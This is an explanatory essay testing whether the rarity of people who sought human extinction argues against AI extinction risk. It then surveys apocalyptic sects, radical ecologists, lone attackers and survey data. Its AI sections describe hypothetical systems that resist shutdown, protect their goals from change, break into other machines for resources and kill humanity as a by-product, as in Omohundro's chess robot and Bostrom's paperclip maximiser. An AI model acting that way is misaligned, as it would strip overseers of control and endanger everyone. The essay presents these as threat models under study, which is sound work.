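# Whether humans have produced extreme optimisers with extinction-level goals, and what the record says about AI risk

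## The argument from the human record

Some people cite the human record as a reason to doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction. Humans have general intelligence, and an enormous number of them have lived, yet historians know of hardly any who devoted themselves to killing everyone. If intelligence tended to produce such projects, the record should contain many more of them. On this view, there is no special reason to expect intelligent machines to pursue them.

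The argument is part of a longer dispute about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Many researchers in the field expect powerful future systems to pursue their goals ruthlessly unless somebody finds a way to prevent it. Critics answer that people do not behave like that, and that large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) mostly do not either. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes describes the dispute as a culture clash in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. He sides with the pessimists but grants that they need to explain what in human brains keeps people from being ruthless all the time. In his dialogue about artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a fictional optimist appeals to the record, objecting to a forecast made "despite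 all the evidence right in front of our eyes".

### The steps

Set out in full, the argument has three premises and two conclusions.

1. Human beings are general intelligences: they can learn and plan across almost any subject.
2. A vast number of them have lived, about 117 billion.
3. Almost none pursued human extinction single-mindedly.
4. So general intelligence does not by itself produce agents that do.
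5. So generally intelligent AI systems probably will not do so either.

The number comes from the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a demographic research organisation in Washington. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* starts with two people in 190,000 BCE, assumes steady growth between a few benchmark dates, and applies a guessed birth rate to each period: 80 births a year per 1,000 people up to 1 CE, 60 from then until 1750, and lower rates since. The births for the separate periods add up to the published total of 117,020,448,575 by 2022. The last nine digits are not meaningful, because no demographic data exist for more than 99 per cent of the time humans have been around. PRB thinks its method may undercount, and Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* also finds the figure too small.

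An error of a factor of two in the figure would not hurt the argument. It matters more that the figure counts births. PRB puts life expectancy at birth at about 10 years for most of human history, so a great many of the 117 billion died as small children, too young to make plans. About 55 billion of the 117 billion, nearly half, were born before 1 CE, and almost none of that group left any record of what they wanted. Step 3 is therefore a claim about the far smaller group of people whose aims somebody wrote down.

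Step 4 can be read in two ways. The weak reading is that intelligence alone does not make an agent want everyone dead. One intelligent person without that wish is enough to establish this, so the other 117 billion people are not needed as evidence. The strong reading is that intelligence brings with it something that keeps the wish rare among intelligent minds of any kind. Step 5 follows only from the strong reading, unless one also assumes that AI systems will resemble people in whatever respect matters.

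The usual reply accepts that such people are rare but attributes this to human psychology. People want many things at once, lose interest in what they already have, and care what others think of them. (Byrnes's explanation relies heavily on an innate reward for other people's approval.) An AI system could be as intelligent as a human without sharing this psychology. If so, how much we can learn about AI from the human record depends on how human-like the AI is.

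A related argument concerns success rather than motive. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, writes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that rapid destruction of the world by an AI looks unlikely on its face, "since no other entity has ever done that". The two arguments are in slight tension, because if almost nobody has tried to end humanity, the fact that nobody has succeeded is poor evidence that the task is hard.

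### What makes an optimiser extreme

An extreme optimiser is an agent that searches widely for ways to advance one goal and gives almost no weight to anything else. The term combines three properties, and an agent can have some without the others: the goal is narrow, no amount of progress towards it is enough, and the agent searches hard for means.

A household thermostat has narrowness without an open-ended want or search. It responds only to temperature, stops when the room is warm, and can take only one action. Someone who would always like a little more money, but who also has a family, a garden and a savings account they never think about, has an open-ended want without narrowness or search. A parent planning a family holiday may search seriously, comparing forty flights and a dozen towns, but they are balancing cost, comfort and the children's moods, and they stop once they have booked.

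An agent with only two of the properties is still not very dangerous. Grace gives the example of a person whose main concern is to win a timed chess game. Their goal is narrow and they search as hard as they can, but the clock limits how far they can pursue it, so it would be silly to spend the game's minutes gathering resources to play better chess. She suspects that many AI goals could be short-term in this way, since people rarely plan a hundred years ahead and may see little profit in building systems that do.

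The same goal can lead to very different actions as a system gets better at searching for ways to achieve it. Grace imagines a series of ever better thermostats, all with a target of 68 degrees. An early one adjusts the heat more cleverly, a later one opens and closes the windows, and the most advanced one maintains the temperature by buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire.

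It is tempting to think that a goal with a clear finishing line would prevent this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues otherwise in a footnote to a paper that shaped much of the later debate (*The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012)). Take an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips, and which always picks the action with the highest expected utility, that is, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. It makes the 32. But it can't be quite certain that it counted correctly and that every clip meets the specification. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent sure and another inspection would bring that to 99.99 per cent. With success worth 1 and failure worth 0, the inspection is worth 0.0009. That is a tiny gain, and the next inspection will bring a smaller one, but the agent keeps going as long as

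gain in probability of success > cost of the next check.

For a person, the right-hand side is never zero, because checking paperclips takes time from other things they want, such as dinner. It can be zero for an agent that cares about nothing else and has resources to spare, and that agent then keeps testing, and acquiring resources for more tests, without end. So the narrowness of an agent's goals partly determines whether it ever stops, because other wants give it a reason to.

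### Extinction as the aim and extinction as a by-product

An extinction-level goal is either human extinction itself or a goal that would cause it if an agent pursued it without limit. In the first case, the agent wants humanity gone and fails if anyone survives. In the second, the agent wants something else, with no upper bound, and humanity dies because people are in the way or made of useful material.

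The standard illustration of extinction as a by-product is an AI that makes paperclips. Bostrom imagines that its sole final goal (one it pursues for its own sake) is to maximise the number of paperclips in its future lightcone, the region of space and time it could ever affect. The goal doesn't mention people, but more paperclips are always better, and making them takes matter and energy, which people also use. Bostrom adds that people are certainly physical resources themselves and might be threats, since they could try to switch the system off. While the system depends on people, cooperating with them may be the best way to get paperclips, but once it expects more paperclips from a world without people, it has a reason to kill everyone.

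The killing in this story would be deliberate, so intention is not what separates the two cases. A better test is to offer the agent everything it wants on the condition that humanity survives. A paperclip maximiser would accept, provided that the offer really didn't cost it any paperclips. Someone who wants every human dead could not accept, because the condition rules out the thing they want. (A person who wants everyone dead in order to end suffering falls somewhere between. They might take the offer if they believed suffering could end some other way.)

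In the classic argument for AI risk, human deaths are a by-product of AI systems pursuing other goals. As Grace outlines it, people build superhuman AI systems, the systems turn out to be goal-directed, most goals they might have would lead to a future about as bad as an empty universe, and the systems are able to take control. One of her examples is an AI told only to maximise company revenue, which benefits the company for a while and then gains enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that harm everyone.

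The human cases people cite are mostly apocalyptic sects, misanthropes and would-be destroyers of the world, who seek destruction itself. They are a poor match for a paperclip maximiser, which would cause extinction as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Step 3 counts people who pursued extinction, so a count of zero would not weaken the paperclip argument. The human counterpart of a paperclip maximiser would be someone with an unlimited appetite for money, territory or converts, and looking for people who wish to end humanity would not identify them.

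### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom built his case from two claims that bear on different steps of the argument. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" refers to the perpendicular axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is goals, an agent could in principle sit at nearly any point.

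The argument depends on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which leaves out any richer idea of reason or wisdom. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and planning is what makes an agent powerful. Bostrom gives a similar answer to the objection that a very intelligent being would discover moral truths and feel bound by them. Even if such truths exist and move everyone who fully grasps them, an agent might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

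There are small exceptions. A very simple system can't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and strongly wanted to be unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is compatible with step 4 on its weak reading. If intelligence doesn't fix goals, there can be billions of intelligent beings who don't want everyone dead. But the thesis undercuts the strong reading, and with it the move to AI in step 5. Something other than intelligence would then have to explain why people's goals are decent, and Bostrom's candidate is that people are all built alike. He compares the political thinker Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different but whose brains would look nearly identical on a table. Among all possible minds, he writes, human beings form a "small and fairly tight cluster".

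But the thesis is about what is possible, and step 5 is qualified with "probably". Someone can accept the thesis and still think that the AI systems people build will have mild, human-looking goals. To argue that inhuman goals are likely, Bostrom adds that a simple goal such as calculating digits of pi would be easier to build into a machine than human values. That is an engineering claim and needs its own evidence.

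### Instrumental convergence

The other claim is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made an early case for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that a harmless goal does not guarantee a harmless system, and listed several "drives", meaning tendencies that appear in advanced systems unless designers counteract them.

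Omohundro's favourite example is a chess-playing robot, which he describes in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his lecture on the paper. A robot that can foresee the effects of its actions will see that better algorithms would improve its play from then on, so it has reason to improve itself. It will also see that a future version with a different goal would stop serving the present one, so it has reason to protect its goal from change. More computing power and energy would help it play, so it has reason to acquire them, if necessary by breaking into other machines. It can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has reason to prevent that too. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the argument to this last point, which he reports his nine-year-old nephew understood easily.

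Bostrom's list is similar: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology, and resources. But his claim is more cautious. Omohundro expects "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system" to develop the drives, while Bostrom writes that many agents would have reasons to pursue these goals in many situations. He also dislikes the word "drive", pointing out that filing a tax return is a convergent goal for people in modern societies even though nobody feels an urge to do it.

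Instrumental convergence makes the count in step 3 irrelevant. If a wide range of open-ended goals give an agent reason to seize resources and remove threats, a sufficiently powerful AI with one of those goals could cause extinction even if it didn't share the rare human desire for it.

This does open the claim to a better version of the argument from the record, because the claim applies to humans as well as machines. More power would serve nearly all human goals, yet very few people try to take over the world. Grace observes that she would like some good romance, and that control of the universe would presumably help, but getting it would be so hard that the idea is laughable. Whether a takeover is the best route to a goal depends on what it would take, and for humans it has almost never been the best route. Bostrom allows that unlimited expansion may be a waste of effort for an agent that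 lacks the technology to gather resources easily, or that faces rivals of similar strength. Both conditions have held for practically everyone who ever lived, so instrumental convergence predicts little world conquest among humans.

Grace's second objection is that the reasoning applies in full only to agents that consistently maximise something. A system can work towards a result in familiar circumstances without taking every new opportunity to bring it about, just as an employee may try to make a shop profitable without ever considering blackmail. She thinks buyers may well prefer such AI, because a maximiser with slightly wrong goals is a nuisance to own.

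Grace also repeats the whole AI argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations are goal-directed, far more capable than any individual, and not obviously in favour of human flourishing, yet most people don't expect them to end the world. One could reply that corporations consist of people, or aren't clever enough, or aren't coherent enough (their choices don't fit one stable set of goals). Grace responds that the AI argument must then include the conditions that corporations fail to meet, and show that AI systems meet them. She is at least looking at the right part of the record, the agents that wanted more of something and had no particular wish for anyone to die.

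## People and groups who wanted humanity to end

Step 3 of the argument from the record is the historical claim that almost nobody has pursued human extinction single-mindedly. Checking it requires looking at the people who came closest and finding out whether extinction was their aim, whether they worked towards it steadily, and what they did. Alarming quotations are not enough, because someone can curse the human race in a diary and do nothing more about it. Preparing for violence does not establish the aim either, since a sect can arm itself for a war that it fully expects to survive.

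The philosopher Émile Torres did much of the early work collecting such cases. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) complained that researchers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects) had studied dangerous technologies closely but had hardly studied the people who might use them. They would mention "psychopaths" or "terrorists" without examining them further.

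### The doomsday button

Torres imagines a future in which every citizen of Earth can reach a doomsday button, and asks who would press it on purpose. Anyone who pressed it to cause extinction would have to be both suicidal, in the sense of placing no value on surviving the event, and omnicidal, wanting every other human dead. Torres calls this combination "true omnicide".

These conditions exclude most violent people. States and political terrorists generally want to survive, and their aims require a living population. Torres cites North Korea and al-Qaeda, which want to change humanity and have no reason to destroy it. A suicide bomber meets the first condition but usually dies for a group that will live on. In a shorter article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), Torres similarly notes that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed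 Northern Ireland by killing everyone in it.

The test is good at sorting wishes but much less good at finding extreme optimisers, because it removes most of what distinguishes pursuing a goal from wishing for it. Pressing a button takes a second. Someone might press it on the worst night of their life, even if they would have been appalled by the idea a week later. A person who pursued extinction would have to keep wanting it for years, while they studied, raised money, found helpers and started again after each failure. Anyone that determined would presumably press the button too, so the people who would press it include the ones step 3 is about, along with an unknown number of others.

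Applying the test to the dead also involves guesswork. One of Torres's examples is Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who lost a long zoning dispute with his town and in 2004 drove an armoured bulldozer into several buildings. Heemeyer was the only person who died. Torres asks what would happen if someone like him held a grudge against civilisation as a whole. That is a fair question for security planners, but as history the case shows only a grudge against one town.

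### Motives and aims

Torres's first typology sorts dangerous agents by motive. The version of 2016 has five categories: superintelligent machines, idiosyncratic individuals, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Torres revised it in two papers of 2018, which the Effective Altruism Forum post *who shapes global risk* summarises. The revised list has four human types. Apocalyptic believers expect the end of the world and would like to hasten it. Radical ecologists think the planet would be better off without people. A further type consists of people with certain moral views, above all negative utilitarians, who hold that only the reduction of suffering matters. The last is the idiosyncratic individual, acting on a private grievance or a home-made mixture of beliefs. (Two hypothetical types complete the list, machine superintelligence with the wrong values and hostile extraterrestrials.)

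Motive turns out to be a poor guide to what someone wants to happen. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, a chapter in the proceedings of a Stanford conference, therefore adds a second typology, by aim. An agent might want to

- kill a large part of the human population,
- destroy civilisation,
- set off global violence or an apocalyptic war, or
- cause human extinction.

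Torres regards aim and motive as largely independent. An agent can have several of the aims at once, but many agents name only one as their ultimate goal.

Radical ecology alone provides examples of three of these. Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, wanted to bring down industrial civilisation but did not want humanity to go extinct. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice his life to press a button if doing so would kill millions of people. He meets Torres's first condition, but nearly everyone would survive. The Gaia Liberation Front, which published a manifesto, wants no humans left. All three reason similarly about nature, but only the Gaia Liberation Front counts towards step 3.

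The chapter also discusses who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe happened. Torres borrows the phrase "Agents of Doom" from the researcher Luke Kemp, whose candidates for most responsible are large institutions such as militaries and fossil fuel companies. Like the paperclip maximiser, these institutions endanger people without aiming to kill them.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The case that writers on existential risk cite most readily is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement whose doctrine drew on Buddhism, Hinduism and Christianity. Its leader, Asahara Shoko, became absorbed in apocalyptic literature. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) relate in *Existential Terrorism* that the group turned to violence after it failed to win election to Japan's parliament. It tried to obtain chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device for causing earthquakes. On 20 March 1995, members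 released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands.

Everyone agrees that Aum was willing to kill on a large scale, but its purpose is disputed. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, Asahara came to believe that Aum must bring on the coming apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* specifies that the apocalypse was to be a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

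Some writers who present Aum as omnicidal also cite evidence that it was not. In SERI's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, a look back at the conference where Torres spoke, Stanford scholars say that Hitler, Stalin and Mao did not seek to end all human life but that others have, including Asahara. They then describe the end times he hoped for as something "that only a few faithful would survive". In 2016, Torres placed Aum among movements that advocated "something along the lines of omnicide", but also quoted the sect's belief that people "with great karma" and people under its own protection would live. Aum's belief that some people would survive is enough to rule it out under Torres's two conditions.

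The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer went further, based on interviews with members after the attack, some of them in jail. According to *who shapes global risk*, he found that the members did not aim to annihilate humanity. They expected outside powers to start a nuclear war and believed that their organisation would bring them through it, after which they would help rebuild the world and hold power in Japan. The apocalyptic language gave meaning to their lives but was not a plan of action.

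Interviews of this kind have limits, because people who belonged to a sect that committed mass murder have good reason to describe themselves as would-be survivors, especially from prison, and ordinary members may not have known what Asahara intended. Kallenborn and Ackerman's view that Aum meant to start the war also fits its search for nuclear weapons better than the view that it was waiting for outsiders to start it. But both accounts have Aum ruling the survivors, so the case belongs under apocalyptic war in Torres's later typology. Aum comes closest to a yes on the second question, since it looked for one kind of weapon after another and built an organisation for the purpose. Even so, it had first tried to win seats in parliament, a goal that depended on people staying alive.

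### Other believers in a final battle

James Ellison led the Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord, a far-right militia in the United States. It began as a Christian fundamentalist group and, according to *who shapes global risk*, Ellison turned it into an active terrorist organisation. He believed that Christ would return only after an apocalyptic race war between white Europeans and everybody else, and that starting the war would therefore hasten his return. The post includes a scenario in which Ellison presses a doomsday button that kills everyone. It is hard to see why he would, because he wanted a war with a winner and the button would kill his own side as well. The group had little success in starting such a war.

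Kallenborn and Ackerman class Ellison's group and Aum as examples of "cathartic utopianism", the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can begin. Many believers think a chosen few will live to rebuild, while others expect everyone's body to die and something immortal to survive. Kallenborn and Ackerman see a danger only in believers who think they must cause the destruction themselves, not in those who are content to prepare for it.

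In March 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, an American sect that believed in salvation by extraterrestrials, killed themselves, expecting to board a spacecraft that they thought was following a comet. They did not try to kill the rest of humanity. Torres found no notable group that wanted both to die and to kill everyone else. The sects that accepted their own deaths did not try to kill other people, while those that wanted mass slaughter expected to survive it. Torres warns that a group combining the two aims could still appear, since the elements of such an ideology already exist.

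The label "apocalyptic" makes these groups look more alike, and more single-minded, than they were. Meggitt (2020), in *The Problem of Apocalyptic Terrorism*, reviewed how researchers use it. He studies religion, and says in a companion essay, *The study of terrorism and the problem of “apocalyptic”*, that he is not a specialist in terrorism. He complains that specialists in religion have contributed little to the subject. He criticises researchers for, among other things, treating "apocalyptic" as another word for "religious" and assuming that an apocalyptic belief always comes first and governs everything else a group does. He sees good grounds for dropping the idea of apocalyptic terrorism altogether, but doubts that anyone will, so he asks for a narrower definition and much more caution.

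The second of those faults bears on whether a group pursued its goal steadily. Analysts of the jihadist group Islamic State (ISIS) have found that its members argue over prophecy and that its leaders stress it more or less as circumstances change, to gain bargaining power, attract recruits or keep members in hard times. *who shapes global risk* presents this as part of Meggitt's case that the label produces false positives. A group that emphasises the end of the world only when recruitment is poor is probably using the idea to serve some other goal.

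Torres's writing on the Islamic State shows how easily the label can be misapplied. In August 2016 Torres listed the group among the near-omnicidal movements because of its prophecies, which include a great battle at the Syrian town of Dabiq. In December Torres wrote that it would defeat its own purpose by using weapons of total destruction, because it wanted Muslim control of the Middle East. The second judgement looks right, because the prophecies require some Muslims to survive and form a victorious army.

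### Radical ecologists

Radical ecologists see people as the cause of the harm, so the idea of a world without people comes more naturally to them than to the sects. R.I.S.E., a radical environmental group of 1972, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small cadre of enlightened revolutionaries. Kallenborn and Ackerman mention it to show how an aim limits the choice of means, since a group that intends to repopulate the planet has to leave it habitable. The plan called for nearly as many deaths as extinction would, but the human species would have continued through the group's members and their descendants.

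*who shapes global risk* describes the Gaia Liberation Front's mission as extinguishing all humans, because people cannot be trusted with the Earth. The group's manifesto calls humankind an "alien species", a "virus" and a "cancer" that must go. It rejects mass suicide as impractical and nuclear war as too destructive. Neither this post nor Kallenborn and Ackerman report that the group did anything beyond writing. It is also hard to know how literally to take the manifesto. Its subtitle is "A Modest Proposal", the title of Jonathan Swift's satire about eating the children of the poor, and it appears on the website of the Church of Euthanasia, an organisation known for provocative stunts. A similar appeal appeared in the *Earth First! Journal* in 1989, in a piece that called for scientific research into a way of ridding the planet of humans but no other species.

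The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, a less violent group, has a better claim to have sincerely wanted extinction. It believes that the Earth would be better off without people and that they should stop having children. As Torres notes, it rejects violence and coercion. The movement accepts almost certain failure rather than act without people's consent, which an extreme optimiser with the same goal would treat as an obstacle to get around.

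James Lee did use force. In September 2010 he entered the Discovery Channel's building near Washington with a gun and explosives and held hostages for several hours, until police killed him. He wanted people to stop having babies, and he demanded that the channel broadcast programmes about improving nature and reversing civilisation. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that made every human sterile. That may be true, but he demanded only a change in programming, which suggests that he still hoped to persuade people.

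Most of these people and groups wanted extinction as a means to something else. The previous section proposed offering an agent everything it wants on the condition that humanity survives. R.I.S.E. would accept a thriving biosphere with a small number of careful humans in it, since that was roughly its own plan. The Gaia Liberation Front might refuse, but only because it doesn't believe that people would stay careful. Someone who wanted extinction for its own sake would refuse even if they believed that people would stay careful.

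### Lone attackers

Eric Harris may have been such a person. In 1999 he and Dylan Klebold killed twelve students and a teacher at Columbine High School in Colorado, and Harris died in the attack. *Who shapes global risk* recounts that he wrote in his diaries that he wanted to see the world burn and to kill mankind. He appears to satisfy both of Torres's conditions, which none of the sects did.

The hatred may have been narrower than the diaries suggest, since the two's plans concerned only one school. In Torres's account, they wanted an attack as spectacular as the Oklahoma City bombing four years earlier, and revenge on school bullies appears to have been the deeper motive. Torres asks what would have happened if they had extended their hatred from their classmates to the whole world, which implies that they hadn't.

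Harris's death is a further reason to doubt that he was pursuing extinction, whatever he felt about it. Someone who wants every human dead has to stay alive until the work is finished, or at least until others can finish it. Harris died in a first attack that could never have reached more than a few hundred people, which fits rage and despair better than it fits a plan. The indifference to survival that Torres's test requires makes a long project harder to complete, unless the person is patient enough to postpone dying for years.

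The most recent case is the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in 2025. *who shapes global risk* connects it with efilism (from "life" spelled backwards), an extreme form of anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence. If everyone accepted the doctrine, the last human would die within about a century, so it implies extinction even if a particular believer doesn't focus on that. The target also fits the doctrine, because a fertility clinic helps people have children. But the births that one clinic assists make no difference to the survival of the species, so the bombing is easier to understand as a protest than as a step towards extinction. The post adds that groups of this kind seem so far to be using only conventional weapons.

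### Motive without means

Kallenborn and Ackerman, two American researchers on terrorism and unconventional weapons, begin their paper by stating that terrorist groups have occasionally sought to destroy human civilisation. They define "existential terrorism" broadly, as attempts to cause extinction, a global collapse of civilisation, or anything so close to either that the difference hardly matters. Aum, R.I.S.E. and Kaczynski all fit somewhere in this definition, so the paper's examples can't be used to count people who wanted extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman class attempts at extinction as terrorism even though terrorism normally sends a message to an audience and extinction would leave none. They argue that the killer might be addressing God, nature or some later species.

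They expect the motive to be more common in individuals than in groups. They argue that, among eight billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly decide to exterminate humanity, whether from despair, delusion or an internally consistent private belief system. But one person can do little, and people who act together usually need a shared motive. An ideology can supply one only if it spreads, and few ideologies that spread could lead a group to want everybody dead.

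The paper concludes that ambition has historically "vastly outweighed" capability, and that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term. *who shapes global risk* describes this as a search that found no group with both the motive and the means. The paper's wording is milder, but its cases support that reading. If anything, the post concedes too much when it adds that groups usually have the motivation, because most of the groups in the paper wanted a catastrophe that would spare them.

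A lack of means explains why nobody succeeded, but not why there is so little sign of anyone trying for long. A group without the means can still recruit, study and raise money for decades. Among these cases, only Aum came close to doing that, and it had a different goal.

The record could be missing people. Torres described the 2018 catalogue as a comprehensive list of those who "expressed, often with great intensity, omnicidal urges". The philosopher Simon Knutsson pointed out in a comment that such a list omits anyone who had the wish but kept quiet about it. This is a serious gap, because a competent person with such a plan has good reason to keep quiet, since publishing a manifesto attracts the police. The known cases may therefore overrepresent people who wanted attention or were only half in earnest, while someone who worked in secret and died before acting would leave no trace. But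 secret projects that need helpers tend to be discovered, as Aum's was, so the gap mostly concerns individuals working alone, who are also the least able to carry out such a plan.

### Extinction as a philosophical conclusion

Some philosophers have reached the idea of extinction by argument, with no plan to bring it about. The best-known argument comes from an opponent. In 1958 the Scottish philosopher R. N. Smart published a short paper in the journal *Mind* against negative utilitarianism. In its strong form, this theory holds that the right action is whichever one leaves the least total suffering, and happiness counts for nothing in the sum. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. If the ruler leaves it alone, people will go on living, and some of them will certainly suffer before they die a natural death. So

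suffering if humanity continues > 0 = suffering if humanity ends at once.

The theory therefore makes it the ruler's duty to use the weapon and become a "benevolent world-exploder". Smart thought this was absurd, and so a reason to reject the theory.

Some writers on existential risk worry that a negative utilitarian might accept the conclusion that humanity should end, rather than reject the theory because of it. Torres thinks that negative utilitarians could become a threat once small groups can get powerful weapons. Kallenborn and Ackerman had not seen any violent group or individual explicitly adopt the view as a platform, though they see a similar idea in sects that want to destroy the world in order to save it. Torres also notes that a negative utilitarian would want a method that was very likely to kill everyone, since leaving survivors in a ruined world could increase suffering. This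 gives negative utilitarians a strong reason for restraint, because most attempts that anyone could actually make would be wrong by that standard.

Knutsson observes that negative utilitarianism may share this problem with classical utilitarianism, which counts happiness as well as suffering and might recommend killing everyone if that were the way to spread more well-being beyond Earth. He suggests that Torres examine whether Torres's own morality implies that killing everyone would be right, and expects the investigation to be complicated. If he is right, many people may hold principles with this implication without having noticed. Calling them omnicidal actors would be strange, because they don't want everyone dead and would give up the principle before acting on it.

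The German philosopher Eduard von Hartmann argued in *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869) that suffering outweighs pleasure, and that history should end with conscious beings jointly willing the whole world out of existence. He thought individual suicide was useless because the will that drives the world would carry on in everyone else. He thought human extinction alone was useless too, because the world would remain and might produce conscious life again. Humanity first had to advance until it understood its situation and could act together. So although his final goal was extreme, he wanted people in the meantime to take part in ordinary life and help civilisation progress.

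### The cases compared

The table leaves out the philosophers, who made arguments but did not act on them. "Unclear" means the evidence does not settle the question.

| Case | Was extinction the aim? | Did they work towards it steadily? | What did they do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | No. Members expected to survive a war and rule afterwards. | They sought several kinds of weapon, but with the war in view. | Killed thirteen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 |
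| James Ellison's group | No. He wanted a race war that would bring Christ back. | Their efforts went towards the war. | Became an active terrorist group and had little success |
| R.I.S.E. | Almost. Everyone was to die except a small cadre. | Unclear | Kallenborn and Ackerman describe a plan and no attack. |
| Gaia Liberation Front | Yes, if the manifesto is sincere | No sign of it | Published a manifesto |
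| Voluntary Human Extinction Movement | Yes, by consent | Only by peaceful means | Asked people to stop having children |
| James Lee | Probably. He wanted an end to births. | No sign of it | Took hostages at a television company in 2010 |
| Eric Harris | Yes in his diaries, though his hatred may have been narrower | No. His plans concerned one school. | Killed thirteen people with Dylan Klebold in 1999 |
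| Palm Springs bombing | Efilism implies it. The bomber's own aim is unclear. | No sign of it | Attacked one fertility clinic in 2025 |

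## How common the wish is and how few could act on it

A list of cases can show that somebody wanted humanity to end, but not how many people per million want this. Researchers have tried to get closer to a rate by asking ordinary people about destruction and by counting violent attempts.

### What people tell survey researchers

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports on what members of the public think about human extinction. In the first study, 143 of 183 Americans (78 per cent) said extinction would be bad. Participants also rated how strongly it needs to be prevented, giving an average of 6.0 on a seven-point scale.

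The other 40 people chose "not bad", the only other option. Someone might choose it because they think the planet would recover, or that nobody would be left to mind. Choosing it doesn't mean wanting extinction, let alone working towards it.

The main experiments used a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Parfit thought it was greater between the second and third, because only extinction takes away humanity's whole future.

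Most people disagreed with him. In a British sample, 213 of 257 participants gave the expected order, and of those only 50 (23 per cent) thought the second difference greater. The share was 19 per cent among Americans and 37 per cent among Oxford students. The British share rose to 77 per cent when the description promised survivors a very long future that was better than the present in every way. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think mainly of the victims. When the catastrophe made people sterile and killed nobody, the British share rose to 47 per cent, but the American rise was smaller and not quite statistically significant.

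Most people give little extra weight to the survival of the species as such, but they care a great deal about the people who would die in an extinction. That concern would be enough to deter almost anyone from trying to cause one.

The 44 people in the British sample who did not give the expected order matter most for step 3 of the argument from the record. The researchers did not ask them the second question. Some may have preferred extinction to ordinary life. Others may have thought the survivors of an 80 per cent catastrophe would be worse off than the dead, or read the scale upside down. A version of the task about zebras gives a rough idea of how much of this is error. In that version, 25 of 246 people (10 per cent) gave an unexpected order, and it is hard to believe that a tenth of the British public wants zebras to go extinct. The figure for humans was 17 per cent, so error of the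 same kind could account for more than half of it. Among the Oxford students it was 34 per cent, which probably reflects how they read the question more than what they want.

The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux asked more bluntly about destructive feelings. Their "Need for Chaos" scale, described in *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (2023), measures agreement with statements such as that society should be burned to the ground. In a 2018 version of the work, about a quarter of respondents agreed with that statement. Another item is about fantasising that a natural disaster wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again. This resembles the plan of the radical environmentalists of R.I.S.E., which also required some people to survive.

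Petersen and his colleagues wanted to explain why some people spread hostile rumours about politicians of every party, and they connect the attitude with frustrated ambition for status. In a follow-up with samples from Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, they found that some of the people who score high on their scale want to tear society down in order to rebuild it, while others seem to enjoy destruction for its own sake. But agreeing with a statement about burning things down takes a few seconds and almost no effort, and no item on the scale describes everyone dying.

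The highest figures come from a survey about punishment. Althaus and colleagues, in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, report on 1,084 people in several countries, and count only those who gave an extreme answer to three separate questions. These respondents

- agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever,
- chose "forever" when asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and
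- said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this.

Between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did between 19 and 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The 1,084 respondents came from at least six countries, so the average national sample was at most about 180 people, and each percentage could easily be off by five points.

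One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, and the wish is horrible. But it is nearly the opposite of an extinction-level goal, because eternal punishment requires the punished to go on existing, and people who answer this way presumably expect the good to be spared. Someone with this wish and unlimited power might produce a future worse than extinction, but would have no reason to kill everyone.

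### Careless answers

Some people in every survey click at random, misread the question or answer as a joke. This barely matters when half the population holds an opinion, but when very few people hold it, these answers can outnumber the sincere ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 10 million intends to end humanity, and that 1 per cent of respondents answer a yes-or-no question about it at random. Even if every would-be destroyer answered honestly, a survey of a million people would collect about 5,000 false yeses and an average of 0.1 true ones, a ratio of 50,000 to 1.

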